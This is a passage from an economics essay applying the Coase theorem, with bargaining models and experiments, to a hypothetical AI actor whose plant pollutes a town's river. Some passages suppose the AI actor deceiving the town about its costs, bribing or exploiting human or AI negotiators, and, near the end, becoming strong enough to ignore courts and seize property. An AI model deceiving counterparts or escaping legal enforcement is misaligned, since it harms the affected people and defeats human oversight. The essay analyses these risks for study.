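When the plant holds the right to discharge, any price between 60 and 150 leaves both sides better off. A skilled negotiator for the plant will push the price towards 150. The river is clean at any price in that range, so a better negotiator on one side needn't make the outcome inefficient, but a higher price could matter a great deal to the town.

Patience is one source of bargaining skill. In a model published by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, two parties take turns making offers, and delay reduces the deal's value to each of them. When offers follow each other quickly, the two sides divide the gain in inverse proportion to their impatience. Suppose each month of delay reduces the deal's value by 10% for the town, whose residents are drinking the water, and by only 1% for the AI actor. The AI actor then gets ten elevenths of the gain of 90, or about 82.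 The price is about 142, compared with 105 under an even split. Giving the town a tireless AI agent doesn't change this, because the residents still have to drink the water during the negotiations.

Krier responds to worries about inequality by arguing that AI agents will become cheap for everyone, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Governments could pay for a basic agent for people who can't afford one, as they do for public defenders. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure, because if agents negotiate better with more computing power, people will spend more on them when more is at stake. They expect the benefit of extra computing power to level off eventually.

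Another reader on the Cosmos Institute site thought that AI agents might differ in ability much more than humans do, and that someone with a more powerful agent might trick the payment system or bribe the official who enforces the rules. This seems the stronger objection for AI actors. Krier's remedies deal with rich and poor people who buy from the same market, and Shahidi and colleagues explicitly set superintelligent AI aside. An AI actor might be better at bargaining than any agent the town can buy.

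Even if an equally good agent existed, the town would need to be able to trust it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends them and which may steer them towards whatever suits the platform. A town would have a similar problem if its negotiator were supplied by the AI actor or built on the same model. The strategy-stealing assumption would have to hold for bargaining too, which means people would need negotiators that are loyal to them and as capable as the AI actor.

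### When each side hides its number

Even if both sides had excellent, loyal agents and communication were free, one side would still have reason to hide its clean-up cost, and the other the harm it suffers, in the hope of a better price. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information for this reason.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller, each of whom privately knows what the deal is worth to them. The two values are independent, and before bargaining starts, a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain. Both are free to walk away, and no outsider puts in money. Under these conditions, no procedure leads them to trade in every case where the buyer values the thing more than the seller does. This holds for any procedure an AI agent could invent,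 even if bargaining takes no time or effort.

One way to get both sides to tell the truth is to charge the town the cost the plant reports and pay the plant the harm the town reports. Neither side can then improve its own price by lying. If the harm is 150 and the cost is 60, the town pays 60 and the plant receives 150. For each deal, an outside party has to supply the missing 90, which is the whole gain from the deal. Without that money, at least one side has a reason to misreport its number, and some good deals fail.

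In the standard worked example, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If they traded whenever *v* was greater than *c*, the average gain would be 1/6. The best possible procedure trades only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. If *d* is the gap *v* − *c*, positive gaps of size *d* occur with density 1 − *d*, so the procedure's average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6. The procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

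Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson showed, also in 1983, that a simple procedure can achieve this. Both sides submit a sealed number, and if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's demand, they trade at the midpoint. In the river case, suppose the harm and the clean-up cost could each be anything from 0 to 200. In the best equilibrium, a town that suffers 150 offers about 117, and the plant asks for 50 plus two thirds of its true cost. The two sides then trade only if the harm exceeds the clean-up cost by at least 50.

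| Plant's true cost | Plant asks | Town offers | Result | Gain from cleaning up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 117 | Deal at about 103 | 90, achieved |
| 90 | 110 | 117 | Deal at about 113 | 60, achieved |
| 120 | 130 | 117 | No deal | 30, lost |
| 170 | 163 | 117 | No deal | None available |

In the third row, the river stays dirty although both sides would have been better off with a deal at 135. Neither side made a mistake. The plant asked for 130 because high demands earn it more on average, even though they sometimes lose it a deal.

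At best, the parties capture 84% of the possible gain, which is fairly good, so private information alone would be a weak reason to give up on bargaining. The same sealed procedure also has equilibria that do worse. If the plant can name one price and refuse to discuss it, the average gain in the 0-to-1 example falls to 1/8, or 75% of what is possible, and the plant keeps two thirds of that. So when information is private, a party with the power to dictate terms can shrink the total gain as well as take more of it.

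AI might help by making it possible to check some of the hidden numbers, which the theorem assumes can't be checked. The plant could let a program that both sides trust read its accounts and report only whether its cost is below the offered price. A plant with high costs would have reason to prove it, so the town could reasonably take a refusal as a sign that the plant's costs were low. Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. These proofs can't show that the plant's accounts are accurate. They help even less with the town's number, because no accounts record how much people mind not being able to swim.

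### When the parties have to learn their own numbers

The two sides may not know their own gains and losses at first. The town, for example, may need years to find out what the waste does to its residents. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid et al., 2024) extends the Coase theorem to this case using a bandit problem, in which players repeatedly choose among options and learn from experience how much each one benefits them. One player's choices also affect the other's payoffs. Without property rights, total welfare falls short of its maximum because the first player learns what is best for itself and ignores the effect on the other. When the players can pay each other, the paper provides a policy for learning to bargain that maximizes total welfare.

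*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extended this to situations that change in response to what the players do. One party first experiments to learn what payments will induce the other to take each action, then uses those payments to steer the other's choices. The total shortfall from the ideal grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

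In the river example, the town might offer 40 one year and 70 the next. If the plant kept polluting after the first offer but cleaned up after the second, the town would conclude that the plant's cost lies between the two. The learning results don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, because they make an extra assumption about how the other side behaves. Helou's proof requires the responding party to follow its incentives reasonably well and to explore in certain ways. He notes that earlier researchers found the losses can keep growing in proportion to time when there is no restriction on how the other party responds.

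A shrewd AI actor might instead refuse 70 this year, giving up a profit of 10, to mislead the town into thinking that the actor's cost is about 130. If this works and the town pays 140 every year afterwards, the AI actor gains an extra 70 each year. The town also has to live with the pollution while it experiments with prices. Some harms, such as a mass poisoning, happen only once, so nobody can learn the right price for avoiding them by trying several.

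### A thousand residents who have to pay

So far the town has bargained as one party. Suppose instead that its harm of 150 falls equally on 1,000 residents, so each loses 0.15 a year, and that the plant holds the right to discharge. Clean water costs 60, or 0.06 per resident. If everyone pays, each resident gains 0.09. But a resident who pays nothing gets the same clean water and saves her 0.06, so each would prefer to free ride, leaving the others to pay.

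In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000), Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson asked whether costless bargaining would solve the problem. They assumed that everyone who takes part reaches an efficient agreement at no cost, and examined the earlier decision whether to take part. In the river example, 400 residents together lose exactly 60, so at least 401 have to take part before they gain anything by paying. If exactly 401 do, each pays slightly less than 0.15 and gains about 0.0004. None of them will leave, because the deal would then collapse. The other 599 pay nothing and gain 0.15 each.

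That outcome is efficient, but the town has to settle which 401 people will come, and everybody would rather be one of the 599 who stay home. If the residents all decide independently and in the same way, the result is far worse. A resident who comes gains 0.0004 if exactly 400 others have come, and loses about 0.15 if more have. She will take the chance only if the first case is about 400 times as likely as the second, which happens only when each resident comes with a probability of about 1 in 600. On average, fewer than two people come, and the river stays dirty. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody comes.

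Krier's instant coalition doesn't address the free-rider problem. His agents can gather 10,000 residents in a nanosecond, but each agent must first decide whether joining benefits its client, and often it doesn't. Agents could sign conditional contracts, under which each client pays only if enough others do. That protects a resident from paying for a deal that fails, but she would still be better off if others signed and she didn't. People often contribute anyway, out of decency or because their neighbours are watching. An agent that pursued only its client's narrow interest might contribute less often.

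The usual solution is to force everyone to pay. A town council can charge every resident 0.06, with no opting out, and use the money to buy the clean-up. Giving the town the right to clean water in the first place also works here, because then the plant has to clean up and the residents don't need to raise any money.

### A thousand residents who can refuse

Giving residents the right creates a different problem when the pollution is worth more to the plant than the harm it does. Suppose running clean would cost the plant 200 and the waste still does 150 of harm. Allowing the waste and compensating the residents would create a gain of 50. But if every resident has a veto, the plant has to buy 1,000 permissions. Once 999 residents have sold theirs for 0.15 each, the plant has spent 149.85. It could pay the last resident up to 50.15, more than 300 times the harm to that resident, before the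 total exceeded the cost of running clean. Every resident therefore wants to sell last, which economists call the holdout problem.

Residents can hold out without being greedy. Suppose each resident loses between 0 and 0.30, with an average of 0.15, and only she knows how much. The plant can afford to offer everyone 0.20. Two thirds of the residents would accept, but the rest would be worse off if they did. With ten residents, the chance that all of them accept is under 2%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. The plant can't pay more to those who lose more, because everyone would then claim a large loss. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that this problem is very general. When everyone in a group has private information and a veto, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows that a deal would be worthwhile.

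Krier illustrates the holdout problem with a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area. He suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns these sums into one take-it-or-leave-it price. He argues that because everyone receives the same payment, homeowners who overstate their minimum won't increase their own payment and may prevent the deal. He adds that the homeowners can negotiate as a group without giving up their property rights.

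It's hard to see how the club could do both. If every member must be willing, the common payment has to satisfy the most reluctant one. In the river example, that is nearly 0.30 each, or nearly 300 in total, but the plant will pay only 200. If the club sells at 0.20 each, a third of the members lose their clean water for less than it was worth to them. Those members have not agreed to the deal, though it may still be good overall.

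Krier offers two further safeguards. The first is a Harberger tax, which is charged on whatever price an owner demands. At a rate of 5%, a resident who demanded 50 for her permission would owe 2.5 a year, which would discourage bluffing. But the tax would also charge a parent who honestly wouldn't accept any ordinary sum for a child's health. The second safeguard would make any coalition that blocks a project compensate the people who would have benefited from it. Residents would lose part of their right, since they would have to pay to use their veto. Both measures could make agreement easier, but they would do so by weakening the right to refuse, which is a poorer town's main protection against a very rich AI actor.

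### Firms that would all gain from restraint

Bargaining also fails because there are too many parties in *The AI Layoff Trap*, where each firm that replaces workers with AI reduces demand for every firm's products. Suppose there are ten firms, and automating one job saves a firm 30 but cuts the ten firms' total sales by 40. The firm that automates bears only a tenth of that loss, or 4, so it gains 26, while the other nine lose 4 each. If every firm automates one job, each saves 30 but loses 40, so every firm ends up 10 worse off, and the workers are worse off too.

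Severance pay would reduce these losses but not eliminate them, since the people laid off would spend some of it. Workers at other firms who keep their jobs and wages haven't suffered direct harm, so they have nothing to negotiate about with the firm that automated.

The firms could bargain with each other instead. A coalition of five would bear half of the lost sales, 20 per job, and would still automate to save 30. A coalition of eight would bear 32, so it wouldn't automate, but each member could gain 26 by secretly automating a job. Firms can't easily see how much a rival has automated, and once it has paid for the systems, they can't make it undo the investment. In the version of the model where automation gets more expensive as a firm does more of it, only an agreement that includes every firm completely removes the excess automation.

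The paper concludes that the fundamental obstacle is the firms' incentives, and that it would remain even if negotiation were costless. This depends partly on definition, because Coase counted policing an agreement as a cost of bargaining, and that cost is very high when nobody can police the agreement. If AI auditors could measure automation reliably and courts enforced the penalties, cheating would no longer be profitable. But each firm would still prefer to stay out of the agreement while the others limited their automation, as in Dixit and Olson's model, and competition authorities might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. The paper's argument also depends on displaced workers earning less afterwards. If they moved into better-paid jobs, they would spend more, and firms would automate too little. The paper proposes a tax on automation, which doesn't need the firms' agreement.

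### Who could sign for humanity?

An AI actor whose waste spread through the atmosphere might harm all eight billion people. Nobody has the authority to make a deal on behalf of all of them. If each person had a veto, there would never be a deal, and if each could choose whether to contribute to a payment, very few would.

Governments are the obvious representatives because they can tax their citizens and bind those who disagree. But there are almost two hundred of them, and an AI actor might need the consent of only one. Suppose ten countries share the air, and waste from an AI actor's plant harms each of them by 15, or 150 in total. Polluting saves the AI actor 60, and it offers one country 20 to host the plant. That country gains a net 5, the AI actor keeps 40, and the other nine countries lose 135 between them. Those nine could outbid the AI actor, since they have more at stake, but each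 would prefer the other eight to pay.

Past treaties suggest how such bargaining might go. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did much better, and every country eventually joined. One difference was that it penalized free riding by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out.

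AI agents could help a representative find out what people want. Krier proposes two modes of negotiation, one where people bid money and another for fundamental community decisions, where everyone has an equal vote regardless of wealth. Voting stops a minority from vetoing terms that the majority accepts. It still leaves out anyone who can't vote, including children and people not yet born, who may bear most of the harm from a long-lasting deal.

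A reader on the Cosmos Institute site doubted that millions of individual agents could bargain directly. The reader argued that making bargaining easier leads to more of it, which creates bottlenecks, and that a supplier may not find it worthwhile to negotiate with every customer. The reader proposed relying on fairly large intermediary institutions instead. A trade union, for example, already bargains for thousands of workers at once.

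Fewer representatives would make agreement easier, but each would be more valuable to corrupt. Suppose one official negotiates for the 1,000 residents, and the plant offers her 10 to let it keep discharging. If she accepts, the plant avoids spending 60 to run clean, and the residents lose 150. A single AI negotiator for all of humanity would be an even bigger target, because an AI actor would only have to deceive it or find a flaw in it once to take advantage of everyone.

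## Do people and AI agents strike such bargains when tested?

Economists began testing the Coase theorem on students in the early 1980s, and at about the same time a legal scholar looked for Coasean bargains among ranchers. More recently, researchers have had AI agents bargain with each other. The results depend heavily on who is bargaining and under what rules.

### Students with a coin and a contract

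Hoffman and Spitzer ran the best-known early test in *The Coase Theorem* (1982). In the simplest sessions, two students received a list of numbers, and each number paid them different amounts. The number that paid one student the most paid the other little, much as dumping saves the plant money but harms the town. A coin toss made one student the controller, who could pick the number alone. The other could offer part of her earnings for a different choice, and the experimenters enforced any agreement the two signed.

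The Coase theorem predicts that the pair will pick the number with the highest total payment, whoever wins the toss. About nine in ten decisions matched this prediction.

The students didn't divide the money as the theory predicts. In one version, the controller could take $12 and leave the other student with nothing, while the best number for the pair paid $14 in total. In theory, the controller should accept no less than $12, and an even split of the extra $2 would give him $13. Many pairs split the whole $14 evenly, which left the controller with $5 less than he could have guaranteed himself. In a follow-up three years later, some controllers won the role in a game of skill and were told they had earned it. They kept far more of the money. The students seem to have felt that winning a coin toss gave them only a weak claim to the money, even though the rules allowed them to take the $12.

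### Owners who ask for more

The pairs in that experiment bargained over cash, which is worth the same to everybody. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested things that people might want to keep. First, 44 Cornell University students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for set amounts. Over three rounds, theory predicted 33 trades and the students made 33. Then half the students received coffee mugs, which sold for $6 in the university bookstore. If owning a mug doesn't change how much a person values it, about half the mugs should change hands, or 11 trades a round. In four rounds, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The typical owner wanted $5.25 and the typical buyer offered less than $3.

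Transaction costs can't explain the difference, because the trading rules were the same for tokens and mugs. Wealth can't explain it either. In another session, some students owned a mug and could sell it, while others could choose between receiving a mug and receiving cash. Both groups faced the same choice between a mug and money, but the owners' median price was $7.12 and the choosers' was $3.12. Kahneman and his co-authors call this tendency to value a thing more once it is yours the endowment effect.

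They also tested bargaining between two people, with no time limit. In each of 35 pairs, the winner of a simple game received a large chocolate bar and the loser received a ticket worth $3 to the loser and $5 to the winner. Twenty-nine pairs traded the ticket. The pairs then bargained over the chocolate, and only seven bars changed hands, when about 17 should have.

The endowment effect could decide whether a river is clean. Suppose the plant would have to spend 100 to operate without polluting. The residents would want 150 to give up a right to clean water but, like the students with the mugs, would pay only about half as much, 75, to get it. The river therefore stays clean if the residents hold the right, because the plant won't pay 150 to save 100, and stays dirty if the plant holds it, because the residents won't pay the 100 a clean-up requires. The outcomes differ even though the residents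 are equally wealthy in both cases and bargaining is free.

The gap may be much larger for serious harms than for mugs. Kahneman and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which people wanted ten to a hundred times as much money to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove the same risk. Later researchers have disputed how general the effect is. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) found that the gap for mugs disappeared when students had paid practice and chose anonymously, and John List (2003) found little sign of it among experienced traders of sports cards. But few people have experience trading their own health, so residents of a polluted town would probably resemble students without practice more than card traders. An AI agent wouldn't remove the problem, because a resident would still name a much higher figure if it asked what she would accept than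 if it asked what she would pay.

### Neighbours who don't bargain

Coase's example was cattle that stray onto a farmer's crops. In 1982 the legal scholar Robert Ellickson went to Shasta County, in northern California, to see how ranchers and their neighbours handled this problem. They mostly ignored the law, which many of them misunderstood. People agreed that an owner should control his animals, and they repaid damage with favours. Offering cash seemed unfriendly. They limited the harm without trading legal rights. A later study of red deer in Scotland reached similar conclusions. Kenneth Vogel, who studied California's nineteenth-century cattle laws over a longer period, found that giving farmers the right to damages tended to increase farm output, although under the Coase theorem output shouldn't depend on who holds the right.

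Real Coasean deals exist. In 2002 the power company American Electric Power agreed to pay about $20 million for most of Cheshire, an Ohio village of about 220 people next to one of the company's coal plants. The residents who sold promised not to sue over their health or property, and most of them left. The plant kept running. Bargaining may not let people stay where they are, because moving the victims can be the cheapest remedy.

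*Atanasov on The Puzzle of Failed Coasean Bargaining* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Alex Atanasov on Kerr v. Revelstoke Building Materials Ltd., a Canadian case in which a forestry mill harmed a neighbouring motel and the two never reached a deal. Bargaining should have been easy, because there were only two sides, each knew who the other was, both could observe the harm, and the law protected both sides' interests in their land. Instead, there were complaints, followed by one-sided attempts to reduce the damage. The motel closed, and the dispute went to court.

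Atanasov argues that the two sides lacked what he calls operational guidance, which is information from institutions that is clear and early enough for people to decide what to do before a loss becomes permanent. The mill and the motel each knew which land they owned. But the law of nuisance forbids only unreasonable interference with a neighbour, and it can take a judge to decide what is unreasonable. Until a judge ruled, neither side could be sure whether the mill had to pay the motel for permission or the motel had to pay the mill for relief. On this reading, the case fits Coase's argument fairly well, because the right that mattered was unclear. But it is only one case, and disputes that people settle rarely appear in law reports.

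Clear guidance may not be enough either. For *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, Ward Farnsworth (1999) interviewed lawyers from twenty American disputes between neighbours in which a court had ruled on whether the nuisance must stop. Everyone knew who held the right after the ruling, but the two sides did not bargain over it in any of the twenty cases. The lawyers mentioned bad feeling between the parties and a distaste for putting a price on what they had fought over. In some cases the winner may have valued the right more than the loser did, leaving no deal to make, but the lawyers mostly doubted that the parties would have bargained even if the court had ruled the other way.

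### What AI agents do with the other side's numbers

Bad feeling might matter less if AI agents negotiated for people. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when about seventy employees of the AI company Anthropic let agents running its model Claude bargain for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. These were ordinary purchases between colleagues, so the stakes were low and nobody had been harmed.

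Erdogan and colleagues then ran controlled tests on ten AI models. Each model bargained mainly against copies of itself and was instructed to maximise its own gain. The tests varied how much each agent knew about the others. In the trading and auction games, an agent with coarse information learned only how the others ranked the goods, or how the others themselves ranked by value and cost. An agent with full information learned the exact numbers, which in theory make bargaining difficult when they are private.

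Full information sometimes made the outcome worse. In the trading game, agents A and B swap two goods, X and Y. In an example built from the study's values, A has two X and one Y, and B has one X and two Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55, while B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives two X for two Y | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| A gives one X for two Y | 65 | 85 | 150 |

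The first trade is best for the pair, but the second is best for A. B still gains from the second, so it may well accept. Once A knows how much B wants X, it can safely demand both of B's Ys for a single X, and the pair loses a quarter of the possible gain. Several models made more such demands when they had full information. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol went from an average of 0.63 per negotiation to 1.50 in markets that gave the second agent more room to make them.

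The losses were larger in the auctions, where three buyers and three sellers simultaneously named one price each and couldn't revise it. Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer values the good at 90. If neither knows the other's number, the seller might ask 55 and the buyer might offer 75, so they trade. If both know both numbers, the seller might ask 80 because the buyer can afford it, while the buyer might offer 50 because the seller can accept it. They then don't trade and lose a joint gain of 50. With full information, sellers running on all ten models set higher markups over their costs, and buyers running on nine of the ten offered less.

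| Game | Model | Share of possible gain, coarse information | Share of possible gain, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

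Claude Sonnet 5 did better in the trading game with full information because it had been missing good trades without it. When the agents had ten goods to swap instead of two, full information helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to the other. A pollution deal could easily have ten terms, covering different chemicals, seasons and stretches of river, so the two-good result isn't a good reason for the town to keep everything secret.

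In a third game, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of one good. Full information often made agreement more likely but the division of the gain less equal. With six messages, copies of Grok 4.7 agreed 80% of the time with coarse information and every time with full information. But under full information, a Grok seller took 98.7% of the gain when it made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. In the river example, where the price can be anything from 60 to 150, the town would pay about 149 if the plant took 98.7% of the gain.

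Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the numbers to a mediator, a third copy of the same model that proposed a trade aimed at maximising the total gain. Both sides could accept or refuse it. All four models tested this way did best when the mediator had full information, and came close to the largest possible gain. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, exact values made the results worse. So it may be safer for the town and the plant to give their numbers to a neutral party than to each other. The mediator did worse than direct negotiation when it had little information, because it couldn't ask questions. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) gives a model the same neutral role but has it first find out what each side wants in a short conversation.

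### Do AI agents split the difference?

Coase expected human bargainers to split the difference, and the students who gave up $5 were more generous than that. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a game that people had already played for money. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10 to 22, for a net gain of 4. But the two sides set the price after the adaptation, and the adapted product is worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer can therefore offer as little as 1, and the seller is better off accepting than getting nothing. A seller who foresees this doesn't adapt the product.

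A similar problem can arise in the river example. If the plant held the right to discharge and spent 60 on a filter that cost nothing to run, the town could then offer only 1 for switching it on.

A contract can protect the seller by giving the buyer an option to buy at 15. The buyer will use it only if the seller has adapted the product, so the seller adapts and earns 15 − 8 = 7. In theory, the contract does not protect the seller if the buyer can also ignore the option and offer a lower price. People in the original experiment, which Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011, often adapted the product anyway, but the AI agents never did.

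| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option, and the buyer may offer a lower price instead | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option, with no other offer allowed | 90.9% | 100% |

The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. When buyers could name the price, they offered 0 or 1 in all but two games, and the sellers expected this. One seller explained that the buyer would gain more by declining the option and offering about 0, "which I would accept." Removing the instruction to maximise profit hardly changed the results, nor did removing the statement that the deal was a one-off. The comparison with people is inexact because the human figures come from a separate experiment with different stakes, but details of the set-up can't easily explain a gap between 67% and 0%.

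Claude Opus 5.5 looked much more generous in Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining game. With six messages and full information, the average balance of its agreements corresponded to a split of roughly 64 to 36. With only two messages, where the first agent made an offer and the second could only accept or refuse, its agreements were very lopsided. The model seems to have shared the gain when the other side could make a counteroffer and kept nearly everything when the other side couldn't. To get a fair price from such an agent, a town would need the power to make counteroffers more than the agent's goodwill.

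Models that bargained with people have sometimes given away too much. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites studies which found that people could exploit the models through persistence and cleverly worded messages, and that the models tended to concede where a person would have held out.

### Contracts that AI agents write themselves

Most of these agents bargained under contracts the experimenters had designed. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own contracts in a game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of coloured squares, and each move requires them to give up a chip of the matching colour. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often need each other's chips. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over;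 otherwise it scores nothing.

Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but without a contract nothing enforced these promises. On average, the six models broke 32% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1%, and the small model Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

Software enforced the strongest contract. Before the first move, the players negotiated who would supply chips for which squares. A separate AI model turned their agreement into a structured list, which both had to accept. The software then moved each promised chip automatically, and a player who couldn't deliver one scored zero. In a second version, the conversation itself was the contract, and the separate model reread it each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. In the third, players promised each other a share of the points they would score for finishing.

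The program-like contract raised the two players' combined score from 77% of the maximum to 89%. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the program-like contract, and only 46% with a contract in ordinary language. Agents using ordinary language had agreed to cover about as many squares as in the program-like version, but that usually wasn't quite enough to reach the goal, and they often refused further trades because they mistakenly thought their contract had already settled the matter.

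Some boards were more like the river case, because one player could finish alone and the other needed help. On these boards, the program-like contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. In about half of these contracts, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares. The stronger player gained little from an equal swap and could have charged much more for its help, since the weaker player would otherwise score nothing. When the players bargained over points instead, the deals were often one-sided, and stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on average. The six models, which include GPT-4.1 and Llama Maverick, were well behind the best ones by late 2026, so a lack of skill might explain why the stronger players asked for so little in the program-like contracts. A more capable agent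 in that position would probably charge more for its help.

Uncertainty makes contracts harder to write. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), two AI agents negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out under randomly varying conditions. The agents wrote contracts that benefited both sides when little could go wrong. In one highly unpredictable setting, only 3 of 9 model pairings wrote such contracts, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better than the AI agents. A contract over industrial waste would have to allow for floods, breakdowns and illnesses that appear years later.

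### Bargaining over a harm

All the AI agents described so far were buying, selling or swapping. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which language-model agents hold defined rights and bargain over damage that one does to another. Helou and *The AI Layoff Trap* study such harms, but in mathematical models.

Two experiments from 2024 come fairly close. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five AI agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river that their factories polluted. The agents could discuss limits, but none of them owned the resource or could sell a right to it. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Andreas Haupt and colleagues tested much simpler learning programs in games, including one where a river filled with waste unless someone spent time cleaning it. The programs did better as a group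 when they could offer each other binding payments. This supports Coase's argument, but the researchers had fixed the form of the contract, so the programs could only adjust its terms and couldn't argue, bluff or propose something new.

Results from sales may not carry over to harms. When a sale falls through, both sides keep what they had, so the agents who lost a third of the possible gain in an auction were no worse off than before it started. But if the plant has the right to discharge and the town can't reach a deal with it, the residents go on drinking the waste, so missing a third of the chances to stop the poisoning would do serious harm.

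The experimenters also enforced every rule, so no agent in these experiments could seize something instead of paying for it. In the trading game, the software rejected any trade that an agent couldn't cover from its own goods, and each side kept what it had if they didn't agree. The program-like contract in CT-Bench transferred promised chips whether or not their owner still agreed. The students with mugs and chocolate bars couldn't take each other's goods either. When Wyse and colleagues left promises unenforced, some models broke most of them, but even those models couldn't take chips that the other player hadn't agreed to give.

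## Why would a stronger party pay for what it can take?

The Coase theorem assumes, as the experimenters arranged, that someone prevents the parties from taking what they want. An AI actor strong enough to ignore the courts could pollute the river without compensating the town, even if the town held the right to clean water. This is expropriation, which means taking another's property without consent or adequate payment. The AI actor could take the town's land, savings and power supply in the same way.

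### Production and plunder

Jack Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force* (1994), complained that economists had studied at length how people make and trade things but had almost ignored how people grab them. He contrasted Coase's theorem, which he stated as the principle that people never pass up a chance to cooperate through mutually beneficial exchange, with what he called Machiavelli's theorem, that no one ever passes up a chance to gain by exploiting someone else. He named the second after Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine writer who thought that good soldiers could always get gold. Taken literally, both theorems are false, since people pass up chances of each kind every day. Hirshleifer's point was that the possibility of a fight affects the deals people make. What a country can get through diplomacy, for example, depends largely on what would happen if it went to war.

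Stergios Skaperdas observed in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus* (2003) that the trader in economics textbooks "will haggle to death over price" but never uses force. In his model, Robinson has fish and Xena, a warrior princess, has coconuts. Each divides some resources between producing food and buying guns. How they share the food depends on their guns, whether they fight or only bargain under the threat of fighting.

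In a simple version, each party starts with 100 units of resources, one unit makes one unit of food, and each gets a share of all the food equal to their share of the guns. If property were secure, they would buy no guns and have 100 units of food each. Without that security, each spends 50 units on guns. If Robinson alone cut his spending to 40, there would be more food, but his share would shrink so much that he would get 49 units instead of 50. So they produce 100 units between them and get 50 each, which is half of what they could have had, even though they never fight.

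Now suppose that Robinson can make four units of food from one unit of resources. With secure property he would have 400 and Xena 100. But he now gives up four times as much food for each gun as she does, so he buys about 42 and she buys 83. She takes two thirds of the food, 167 units to his 83. Skaperdas found the same pattern in history, where knights and lords generally lived better than the peasants who fed them.

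People might even gain from this if AI actors were better at producing things but no better at fighting. That seems unlikely to last, because many of the abilities that make an AI actor productive would also help it fight. Skaperdas described the pattern as a tendency with exceptions.

### Contracts with whoever controls the courts

If a strong AI actor's dumping costs the town more than it saves the plant, the town could still offer to pay the AI actor to stop. In his 2003 paper *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu examined this kind of offer to rulers whose policies cost their subjects more than the rulers gain. If Coase's reasoning worked in politics, the subjects would pay such a ruler to change the policy, and bad policies would disappear.

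Acemoglu argued that no Coase theorem holds for those who control enforcement. Suppose a ruler earns 10 a year from a monopoly that costs the merchants 50, and they offer him 20 a year to abolish it. If they pay first, he can keep both the money and the monopoly, because he controls the courts. If he gives up his power first, he can't go back on the deal, but he also can't make the merchants pay. They therefore fail to reach a deal, even though both sides can see that they would gain from it.

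An AI actor that controlled the courts, or could defeat them, would be in the ruler's position. It might sincerely want the town's 105 a year but be unable to make a promise that anyone believed. Its strength would then be a disadvantage, and it might gain by giving some of it up if it could be sure of being paid afterwards.

Galiani tested the idea with Gustavo Torrens and Maria Lucia Yanguas in *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment that varied people's ability to make binding commitments when they bargained. Groups did better when their members were more able to commit, even when only one player could do so, and when using that ability required a shift in political power. But the experimenters enforced the commitments, and nobody outside the bargain could do that for a treaty between all humans and all AIs. Salib and Goldstein point out that if one side broke an agreement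 not to destroy each other, nobody would be left to sue.

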